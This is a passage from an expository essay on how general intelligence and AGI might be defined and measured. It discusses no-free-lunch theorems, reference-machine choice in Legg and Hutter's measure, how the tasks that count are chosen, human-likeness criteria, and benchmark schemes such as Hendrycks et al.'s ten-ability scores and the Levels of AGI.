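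The ranking of Armstrong's three minds depends on how their abilities are combined into a single score. The lopsided mind ranks first by sum or product, but the balanced mind ranks first when each is scored by its weakest ability. Using two numbers, capability and generality, loses less information, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the scale of difficulty.

However, some comparisons don't depend on such choices. A mind with scores of (20, 20, 20) ranks above one with (10, 10, 10) under any formula that rewards ability. The arbitrariness matters most when a machine is much better than humans at some things and much worse at others, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be.

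A single scale loses more information when abilities are only weakly correlated. In humans, correlations between cognitive tests are moderate, averaging about 0.45 to 0.50 according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). In language models they can be much stronger. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined 19 models with results on the same five standard tests of general knowledge, science, coding and mathematics. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in human tests.

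One number may describe language models less well than this suggests. Krakauer warns that newer models do better than older ones at almost everything, which inflates the correlations, and that all of them learn from similar text. When he grouped models by release date and used four of the benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The later group contained only four models, so this fall may not be reliable. The benchmarks were also all written problems, so a strong correlation between coding and mathematics doesn't show whether a system that is good at both can do a physical task such as grasping a cup.

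Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as we do, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either. AI's mistakes can also look strange. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier mislabels it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against some critics' view that these mistakes prove the classifier never understood what it was looking at. People also make systematic mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and we don't usually take those as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

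Odd failures can happen even within a narrow skill. At the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, the program Zappa won every game except one, a draw against Fute, which lost all its other games. Going by its opponents' results, this was Zappa's easiest game, but Zappa was still the strongest program there.

The generality metric can show how much an odd failure matters. Suppose the steady agent failed one of the level 1 tasks but solved one at level 6 instead. Its spread would rise from 0 to 1, still far below the patchy agent's 5. A single odd failure is therefore weak evidence against generality, while failures at half of all easy tasks would be strong evidence. The cause of a failure also matters. A machine that misreads doctored photographs may hardly ever encounter one. Being unable to remember the previous day is more serious, because it will interfere with almost any job that lasts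 a week. A weakness that serious should cause failures at many different tasks, so the metric should reflect it without the need for a harsher average.

### Whether difficulty depends on the mind

Whether a failure counts as odd depends on which tasks count as easy. A calculator can easily multiply two 20-digit numbers, which is hard for a person, but it can't recognise a friend's face, which most people do easily. A difficulty scale based on human failure rates will tend to make machines' abilities look uneven, and one based on machine failure rates will do the same to humans' abilities.

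Basing difficulty on a mixed population of humans and machines doesn't solve this, because the result depends on who is in the population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding enough copies of a program that could solve only one kind of hard problem would make everyone else look like specialists. This could happen in practice, because AI programs are easy to copy.

The researchers prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself, but someone must still decide which features matter. Having more odours to remember makes a task harder for a rat but hardly affects a computer that keeps a list. For the iris flowers, they tried two measures of difficulty. One was how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species, and the other was how many steps a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, needed to classify the flower. Neither measure refers to a mind, but the choice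 between them changed which of the 419 programs ranked as the most general.

The most promising candidate for a neutral measure of difficulty is Leonid Levin's Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. For each program that produces a solution, one adds its length in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and Kt is the smallest total. A problem is hard if every solution needs a long program or a lot of computing. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used Kt to set the difficulties in the letter-series test, and the 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45. They therefore tended to find the same series hard, although Kt used no data about humans. This is encouraging, but letter series follow short, explicit rules, and Kt might be a much poorer guide to what people find hard about faces or walking.

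Kt also depends on the reference machine that runs the programs. On a machine with face recognition built in, a very short program could recognise a face, so the task would count as easy. The human brain is rather like such a machine. Bill Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, in Legg and Hutter's measure, a suitable choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. Ruling out such contrived machines would help but would still leave many reasonable ones to choose from.

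*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) reports a more general objection from Melanie Mitchell. She considers it a fallacy to describe intelligence without reference to the limitations, strategies and goals of a particular kind of agent. Human learning, for example, depends on curiosity, imitation and noticing where other people are looking. A child who follows her father's glance can learn the word "kettle" from a single remark. A learner that ignores where he is looking has a much harder task, because the same remark could refer to anything in the kitchen.

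We can therefore define difficulty without reference to humans, but the definition still depends on what we assume the learner can already do. The best check is to repeat the analysis with several reasonable scales of difficulty. If a machine failed many easy tasks on every scale, it would be hard to attribute the result to a human point of view.

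## Which environments count

The phrase "a wide range of environments" gives little help in choosing tasks, whatever scale of difficulty one uses. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter allow an environment to be anything from a large, complex world to tic-tac-toe. If tic-tac-toe counts, so does a single multiplication problem, and a program that could multiply any two numbers below 100 million would outcompete humans in 10¹⁶ environments. There are far fewer human occupations, but a machine that outcompeted humans in most of them would have a much better claim to general intelligence.

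How wide a range of environments an agent can handle depends on which environments we include and how much each one counts. We could avoid choosing by including every possible environment and counting them all equally, but then no agent would do better on average than any other.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for search problems. In their setting, a problem is a function f that gives each of a finite number of points one of a finite number of values, much as a map might give the height of the ground in each square. A search algorithm looks up one point at a time and can use the values it has seen to choose the next point. It never looks up the same point twice. After m look-ups it has an ordered list of m values, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and for any m and d,

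Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum covers every possible problem f. If the algorithms involve no chance, each probability is either 0 or 1, so the sum simply counts the problems on which an algorithm would end up with the list d. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates the theorem in terms of probability: on a problem drawn uniformly at random, the list of values has the same distribution whichever algorithm produces it.

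Every algorithm therefore has the same average score on any measure of success that depends only on the values found. For example, if the goal is to find the highest square on a map, moving downhill works as well as moving uphill when averaged over all possible maps. The theorem does not cover measures such as running time, which can differ between algorithms.

A related theorem covers learning from examples. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that it concerns predictions about cases outside the training data. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a string of bits begins 1111 and three more bits will follow. One predictor, Majority, always predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, which here means 1 every time. Another, Switch, always predicts the opposite of the last bit. There are eight ways for the string to continue, and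 the table gives the number of bits that each predictor gets right:

| Next three bits | Majority | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both predictors average 1.5 out of 3, the same as tossing a coin. Each gets all three bits right once, two right three times, one right three times and none right once. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes this pattern in general terms, stating that for any given amount of error, every learning algorithm makes that much error in the same number of possible situations. Whatever the bits so far, half of the possible continuations have a 1 next and half have a 0, so the earlier bits don't help predict the next one.

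Wolpert compares two hypothetical scientists who test the same learning methods on data held back from training. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. Wolpert concludes that their predictions about new cases are equally good on average over all possible worlds.

One predictor can beat another on more continuations even when their average scores are equal. In the table, Switch beats Majority on three continuations and loses on two, but it wins by smaller margins. Wolpert notes that the same can happen with search algorithms. Winning more often in this way does not indicate intelligence, because neither predictor can learn anything from the string.

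In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a similar result for agents that act to earn rewards. He considered environments with a finite number of states, gave equal weight to all those of the same size, and left out any that could return to an earlier state. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0. An agent cannot tell them apart before it acts, and it never returns to that state to use what it has learned. Every agent therefore gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. AIXI, a human and an agent that always takes the same action would all tie, so no machine could meet the environment criterion.

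### Giving simple environments more weight

The usual reply is that the world's problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Chollet makes this reply in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, pointing out that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems. This happens if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set among its points always produces another problem in the set. Real landscapes do not meet this condition, because neighbouring squares on a map usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would produce a map unlike any real landscape. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem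 people face in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

However, knowing that the world has some structure does not show which algorithm to use. Wolpert and Macready proved that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems. Averaged over all possible distributions, all algorithms perform equally well. An agent can therefore outperform others only if its assumptions suit its world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which initially knows nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system would do better than AIXI at driving and worse at unrelated tasks.

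Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of Majority and Switch on the bit string. Suppose the continuation 111 has a weight of 1/2 and the other seven share the rest equally. Majority then averages 2.14 correct bits and Switch 0.86. If 010 has the weight of 1/2 instead, Switch averages 2.14 and Majority 1.29.

Legg and Hutter's formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. This favours predictors like Majority, because a long run of ones has a shorter program on any ordinary computer than a sequence that starts to alternate partway through. Wolpert sees no conflict between this preference for simplicity and his theorems, since the preference is an assumption about which problems are likely.

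Hibbard also questions whether shorter programs should get more weight. Occam's razor favours short answers, but the environments in an intelligence test are the questions. Longer programs can produce harder questions, so one could argue that they deserve more weight. With infinitely many environments, though, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

### Rigging the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. Switching to another machine changes the length of each shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. But 20 extra bits are enough to reduce an environment's weight to about a millionth of what it was.

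Hibbard showed how to rig the machine in favour of any environment, such as chess against a particular opponent. The rigged machine runs that game when its input is the single digit 1. It runs an ordinary program only if 11 zeros precede it, and does nothing useful with any other input. The game's one-bit program gives it a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together have a weight of less than 1/1,000. Deep Blue would score at least 0.5 if it always beat this opponent, while an agent that always lost this game but was perfect at everything else would score less than 0.001.

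A bad choice of machine does only limited harm to a system that only predicts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor that favours simple hypotheses makes a limited number of mistakes on any fixed sequence a computer can generate, and that changing the machine alters this number only by a constant. The predictor sees the right answer each time, even after a wrong guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad assumption can stop it from ever discovering its mistake.

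*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how this weakness can make AIXI follow an arbitrary rule, such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which AIXI is almost certain from the start that breaking the rule will bring zero reward forever. AIXI obeys as long as it expects obedience to earn more than some tiny amount, say 1% of the maximum reward. Because it never breaks the rule, it never discovers that the penalty isn't real.

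Leike and Hutter proved that a version of AIXI built on such a machine can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on the original measure. They also showed that the measure can be altered so that an ordinary AIXI scores almost 0 while some other agents score almost 1. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. The same method works against any agent whose first action is predictable. For any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. Hutter had helped devise both AIXI and the formula, and he and Leike concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory".

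Researchers have proposed several ways to exclude such machines. According to Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them. He imagined moving at random between machines, with moves to easily simulated machines more likely, and looked for a stable pattern in where one would end up, but no such pattern exists.

Another proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and some standard machine in both directions. Leike and Hutter object that someone must then choose the standard machine. The limit on length would also have to be strict to exclude rigged machines. If the threat keeps AIXI obedient whenever it expects more than 1/1,024 of the maximum reward, programs for the standard machine need only about ten extra bits to run on the rigged one. The translator in the other direction can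 also be fairly short if the rule is as simple as "do nothing".

Hibbard suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers as actions and observations, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum would stop a few very short programs from dominating, and the maximum would make the set of environments finite. He acknowledged that building in arithmetic would tilt the set towards environments that resemble the physical world, but he wanted this tilt because he thought our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in that world.

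Nobody would seriously use the rigged machines, and nobody has shown that choosing among sensible machines changes many comparisons that matter. But we can tell that a machine is rigged only because we already have some idea of which environments should count. Giving one chess game half the total weight seems absurd because we know that the world contains much besides chess, and the formula cannot supply that knowledge.

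### Problems that no general mind can solve

Even with sensible weights, no agent does well in every environment. In Yudkowsky's example, someone picks a long random string, computes its cryptographic hash, and writes a tiny program that stores the string. When asked which string produced that hash, the program returns it at once. If the hash function is secure, no mind that fits inside the physical universe can do the same, except by looking inside the program or tricking someone into revealing the answer. For a string of 256 random bits, a computer that tried a billion billion strings a second would need more than 10⁵⁰ years on average to find it.

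Anyone can make as many of these problems as they like. In each one, even the most general mind imaginable would lose to a scrap of paper with the right string written on it, and to the human who chose the string. A definition that required a machine to outcompete humans at everything would therefore exclude every possible machine.

Leike and Hutter proved that, for any agent, no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. If a second agent ever acts differently from the first, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second no reward from then on. So any agent that does better than a human, or even than a program that does nothing, in some environments must do worse in others.

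*The Relativity of AGI* poses a dilemma for anyone who defines AGI as a universal problem solver. A definition that covers every task includes some that no program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. If the definition leaves those tasks out, its meaning depends mostly on which tasks one chooses to keep.

Some minds are still more general than others. Humans, for example, can learn far more than chimpanzees can. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) accepts that every real system will learn some things unacceptably slowly and will therefore favour certain goals and environments. The hash example is an argument only against making perfect generality the standard.

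### Ways to choose a scope

Goertzel makes the choice of scope an explicit part of the definition. His "pragmatic general intelligence", described in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), generalises Legg and Hutter's measure. It uses one distribution, ν, to weight the environments and another, γ, to weight the goals within each environment. Goals need separate weights because the same forest might matter to one agent for its timber and to another for its birds. If V(π, μ, g) is how well agent π achieves goal g in environment μ, the score is

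Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g)

summed over all environments and goals, with each goal judged over a period that suits it. Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version that adjusts performance for the computing effort spent on each goal.

Suppose there are only two environments, a trading floor and a fishing boat, with one goal in each. A machine scores 0.9 at trading and 0.2 at fishing, while a human scores 0.5 at both. The machine ranks higher if trading has more than about 43% of the weight, and the human ranks higher if it has less. A broker and a trawler captain could therefore agree on every score but disagree about whether the machine or the human is more intelligent, because they weight the environments differently. Goertzel's definition makes these weights explicit but doesn't provide a way to choose between them.

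OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work", so the labour market determines which environments count. This is practical because the work is real and varied, people are already paid to judge whether others have done it well, and wages provide a rough way to weight different kinds of work. It also ties the definition to whether AI could do people's jobs, which many people want to know.

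But this scope depends on the society and the period. In a country where nearly everyone farmed, autonomous ploughs, harvesters and milking machines might do most of the valuable work and be useless for anything else. The definition would then count a collection of narrow machines as a general intelligence. The definition also excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

Prices create another problem, because they change when machines succeed. If a machine made translation almost free, translation might make up a smaller share of economic value, and the jobs the machine could not do would make up a larger share. If value is measured at current prices, a machine could therefore meet the definition and then stop meeting it without getting any worse. Fixing the list of jobs and their weights in a particular year would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the year. The word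 "most" is also ambiguous, since a machine could do most of the tasks in an economy without doing the work that earns most of the wages.

Chollet would choose tasks that matter to humans. He argues that we cannot build or measure a broad ability without specifying the range of tasks it should cover, and that the human range is the only one we can meaningfully test. He considers the value of one range over another "entirely subjective", and doubts that we would recognise intelligence in a system whose abilities had nothing in common with ours.

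His argument is more convincing about which abilities interest people than about which ones they can test. People can test abilities that no human has, provided they can check the results. For example, nobody can find the prime factors of a 200-digit number by hand, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors to check them. Two chess programs can play each other at a level no human could reach, and we can still tell which won. But people chose chess and factoring because they care about them. They could just as easily test how well machines rearrange meaningless symbols according to arbitrary rules, but hardly anyone would want to know the result.

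### AGI relative to a distribution

*The Relativity of AGI* builds this dependence on scope into a formal definition. A system is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as memory, time and training data. Among other things, it must succeed on all but a small fraction of tasks drawn from the distribution, and experience with some tasks must help it with others, a requirement meant to exclude a collection of unrelated skills. On this view, calling a system an AGI without specifying the distribution is meaningless.

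The paper's theorems do not all support so strong a conclusion. The paper proves that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another by using two distributions with one task each, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. This shows that the label can change with the distribution, but not that it would change between two broad and reasonable ones. A system could qualify under both of those and still fail under a distribution that contains only a task it does badly.

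The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system stop being an AGI, but its proof requires a change larger than the fraction of tasks the system is allowed to fail. Suppose an AGI is allowed to fail 5% of tasks and a system fails 1%. If 3% of the distribution moved to tasks the system cannot do, it would fail at most 4% and still qualify. Only a system already close to the limit is sensitive to very small changes.

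Another theorem covers systems that must do well under every distribution of tasks. A distribution can put all its weight on a system's worst task, so the system's guaranteed score is its score on that task. If the tasks include breaking a secure hash, the guaranteed score is practically zero. A claim that a system is general under many distributions therefore has to limit which distributions count.

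Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every choice of scope reflects values. The examples above support this claim. A scope based on wages gives a banker's work more weight than a nurse's, and one based on examinations favours what schools teach. Legg and Hutter's weights are not based on any human activity, but they still make success in simple environments count for more than success in complex ones.

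Choosing which environments count involves values, but that does not make the results a matter of taste. Officials had to choose the decathlon's ten events, and a different ten might favour different athletes, but once the events and points are fixed, nobody's preferences decide who wins. An athlete who won under every reasonable selection of events would have a claim to all-round ability that did not depend on the officials' choice. A machine could have a similar claim to generality if it beat humans in sets of environments chosen by people with very different values.

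### Whether a list of environments brings back the human standard

The environment criterion arguably contains a human standard, even though its wording refers to humans only as competitors. To rank agents fairly across environments, someone must decide which environments count, and people will choose those that matter to people.

The no-free-lunch results and the rigged machines support the claim that someone has to choose which environments count, but it is less clear that the choice must reflect human interests. One could start from the physical world instead. An agent on any planet with weather would need a source of energy, and would usually do better if it could predict storms, repair damage and cope with rivals. A nonhuman engineer might draw up much the same list. But physics alone does not determine how much each environment should count. If environments were weighted by volume,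 almost all the weight would go to nearly empty space. Someone still has to decide what is worth doing in the physical world, and so far only humans have done so.

However, a list of environments chosen by humans need not favour agents that resemble humans. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* groups Chollet's puzzle test with other attempts to measure intelligence independently of how a system works, even though Chollet ties his scope to human concerns. The machine from another planet successfully runs a chemical plant, a fishing fleet and a trading account, though it senses by radio echo and has no interest in stories. A list of such businesses would select tasks by human interests but leave open how an agent does them.

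If the list instead consisted mostly of recognising faces, telling jokes and guessing what a toddler wants, the same machine would fail most of the tasks because it was not like a human. Choosing these environments would therefore reintroduce the human-form criterion. Most actual lists fall somewhere between the two, because even running a fishing fleet involves persuading a crew to go out in the rain. One way to test how far a list favours human form is to give the agent the same information in a form that suits it, such as echoes instead of photographs, and count how many of its failures disappear.

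Limiting the environments to those humans care about also makes the environment criterion harder for a machine to meet. A simple learning program might beat people across all computable environments, as Legg and Hutter suspected, but still lose to them at cooking, nursing and running a shop.

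## What it means to resemble an enhanced human

A test with tasks involving faces, jokes and toddlers favours machines that resemble people, but a machine can resemble people in some respects and not in others. A shop-window dummy has a human shape but no abilities. A calculator gets the same answers as an accountant but has almost nothing else in common with one. The human-form criterion has no definite meaning until one specifies which respects matter and how far an enhanced human can differ from an ordinary one.

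### Five kinds of likeness

In a 2019 paper on defining artificial intelligence, Wang listed five ways a machine might resemble a human mind: in structure, behaviour, capability, function or principle. These correspond to the research aims in his earlier online introduction.

A machine with a human structure copies the brain itself. The clearest example is a brain emulation, a hypothetical program that simulates every neuron in a scanned brain and the connections between them. An accurate enough copy would have whatever makes the original person generally intelligent, even if nobody understood how the brain worked. But the right structure does not guarantee intelligent action. For example, an emulation of an anaesthetised brain could not solve problems until the simulated drug wore off.

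The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game", checks for human behaviour. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, point out that modern language models pass some versions of the test, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. The test also penalises enhanced minds. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that answered correctly at once would reveal itself, so a mind with enhanced arithmetic could pass only by hiding the enhancement. The human-form criterion therefore cannot simply require a system to pass the Turing test.

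Capability means being able to do what people can do, by any method. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing a machine by sending it into an unfamiliar kitchen to make coffee. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. A system that switched between five narrow programs might pass all five. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of the tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but doubt that passing them all would show that it is.

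A system resembles a person in function if it has the same mental faculties, though not necessarily the same underlying mechanisms. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of speech and other outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

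Resembling a human in principle means following the same general rule. Wang proposes that this rule is to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which a brain and a computer could do in quite different ways. At this level of abstraction, humans are only one of many possible examples of intelligence.

The machine from another planet would not resemble a human in structure or behaviour. It would be good at running a fishing fleet and bad at understanding a novel, so its capabilities would only partly match ours. It might, however, work on exactly the same principles as a human mind. Defenders of the human-form criterion who want to exclude the machine therefore have to rely on the more concrete kinds of likeness. If likeness in principle is enough, the criterion no longer requires anything peculiar to humans.

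### What "enhanced" can add

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and each suggests a different way to enhance a human. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can but much faster. Bostrom estimates that a brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group across many fields. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, with a gap roughly like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

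Extra speed seems to preserve human likeness best, because each thought follows the last just as it would in the original brain. But behaviour depends on surroundings as well as the brain. If a friend took three seconds to reply, the emulation would experience a wait of more than eight hours. It might soon stop talking to ordinary people and develop interests that none of them shared.

A collective can fail to resemble a human even when each of its members does. A thousand copies of one lawyer, for example, would together resemble a large law firm more than a person.

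Improvements in quality are the hardest to picture, since they may include talents that no human has. Even an increase in an existing ability could change how a mind works. People write in chapters, draw diagrams and invent notation partly because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. Someone who could hold ten thousand might need none of these aids, and might do mathematics in a way nobody else could follow. Increasing an ability does not always improve a mind, however. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting, the removal of outdated or irrelevant information, among the abilities that make up memory, and a person who remembered everything would lack that ability.

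An enhanced human does not stop being human-like at any sharp point, since a person's memory could be extended one item at a time. Counting every mind that small improvements could eventually produce from a human one would be too loose, because enough small steps could lead almost anywhere, just as they led from fish to people. A stricter rule is that an enhanced human must still be able to do everything an ordinary human can, at least as well. The fast emulation passes, whatever its interests. Under this rule, though, resemblance consists only in having the full range of human abilities, so a machine built on entirely different lines would also pass if it had them.

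It is also unclear whether an enhancement has to be part of the mind. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because the two are often impossible to separate. They acknowledge that this is rather like concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. For example, a system that looks up historical dates on the internet shows that it can search, but not that it can remember. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants the same tools.

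### Yardsticks and templates

Definitions of general intelligence can use humans as a yardstick, which sets a level of performance, or as a template, which sets a pattern of structure, behaviour or abilities that a system has to fit. James Watt used horses as a yardstick when he rated steam engines in horsepower. If he had also required an engine to have four legs, he would have used them as a template too.

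The environment criterion measures a system's performance against that of humans. The human-form criterion uses humans as a template, although "enhanced" allows a system to exceed it. A definition contains the human-form criterion if a system could fail it by being unlike a human, however well it performs. Under the environment criterion, a system can fail only by performing too badly.

However, the more human abilities a definition measures separately, the more closely a system has to follow the human pattern of abilities to pass. Genewein and colleagues point out that two agents with similar universal intelligence scores below the maximum may be good at almost entirely different tasks. Suppose a person scores 50 in each of ten abilities and a machine scores 100 in five of them and 0 in the rest. Both have a total of 500, so the machine matches the person if only the total counts. If the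 definition requires a score of at least 50 in every ability, the machine falls short in five.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether those tasks include everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or everything important that humans can do. A definition that uses either of the last two ranges takes humans as the template for which tasks count, even if it leaves open how the system works.

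### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (breadth and depth of ability) of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and divides those into many narrower ones.

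Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10% and divided that weight among its parts. The 10% for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of 2% for deduction, 4% for induction, 2% for understanding what other people know or believe, 1% for planning and 1% for adaptation. In one question about what other people know, the system has to say whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps is likely to know about the mould. To test adaptation, the system has to sort cards by an unstated rule, which it must infer from being told whether each choice was right.

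Their published scores cover two of OpenAI's models:

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
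| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total is one point lower than the average Fourati calculated. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those came from seeing and hearing, for which GPT-4 scored nothing. Neither model earned a point for storing new memories, so both would be unable to say how a draft novel ended if they had read it the day before. Both retrieved ideas fluently but often made things up. One test question is what Napoleon's key strategy was in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never campaigned there.

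These scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions and relies on the 2025 results to conclude that the systems tested do not qualify. It also notes that the definition does not specify whether a system may wait for a prompt.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for companies to raise a score by training on the questions, but it also means two graders may reach different totals for the same system.

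The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but adding up the scores does not capture that limit. They note that a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired because it stored no long-term memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati found the same problem within single abilities. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its average was 80%, but its geometric mean was only 6.3%. Using a formula like the geometric mean makes the template much stricter.

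The well-educated adult sets the level of performance a machine must match, and the list of ten abilities sets what it is tested on. If the machine from another planet had no sight, hearing or written language, it would score zero on reading and writing, visual processing and auditory processing, so its total could not exceed 70%, however well it ran the chemical plant. Critics call such results anthropocentric. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and suggest adapting them to other languages and cultures, but adapting them to other senses would be a much bigger change.

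They also partly specify how a mind should work. They want to know whether systems have the underlying abilities that humans have, and worry about "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a huge record of past work each time it starts a task. They consider this inefficient and expensive, and say it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

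A test that included long jobs would catch the workaround if it fails on them, without any reference to how people remember. Objecting to the workaround even if it succeeds means requiring a machine to remember as humans do. Burnell and colleagues don't require this. They point out that the division into short-term and long-term memory describes mechanisms in the human brain that may not be relevant to AI, and they would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They treat reading similarly. Language models receive text without having to see it, and a model has to understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

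Burnell and colleagues use ten human faculties as a template for the range of abilities. They argue that a system with a serious weakness in any of them would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Cooperating with coworkers, for example, seems to need social cognition. If the argument is right, the template could help predict performance as well as describe humans. But they say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty affects practical work, and they expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines.

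They criticise earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. They plan to give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperformed. They have published only hypothetical profiles, including one for a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties.

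Few people would match that profile. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, which is about as high as the average correlation between human tests gets, and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be. A machine that matched the typical person in every faculty would have more even strengths than most people. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues say that their 100% score describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. Using either standard as a minimum for general intelligence would exclude most humans.

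### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, again with Legg as a co-author, do not specify a list of faculties. Their "Levels of AGI" rates systems by performance, which means how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, which means the range of tasks on which they reach a given level. There are five levels of performance above the absence of AI:

| Level | Performance required |
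|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

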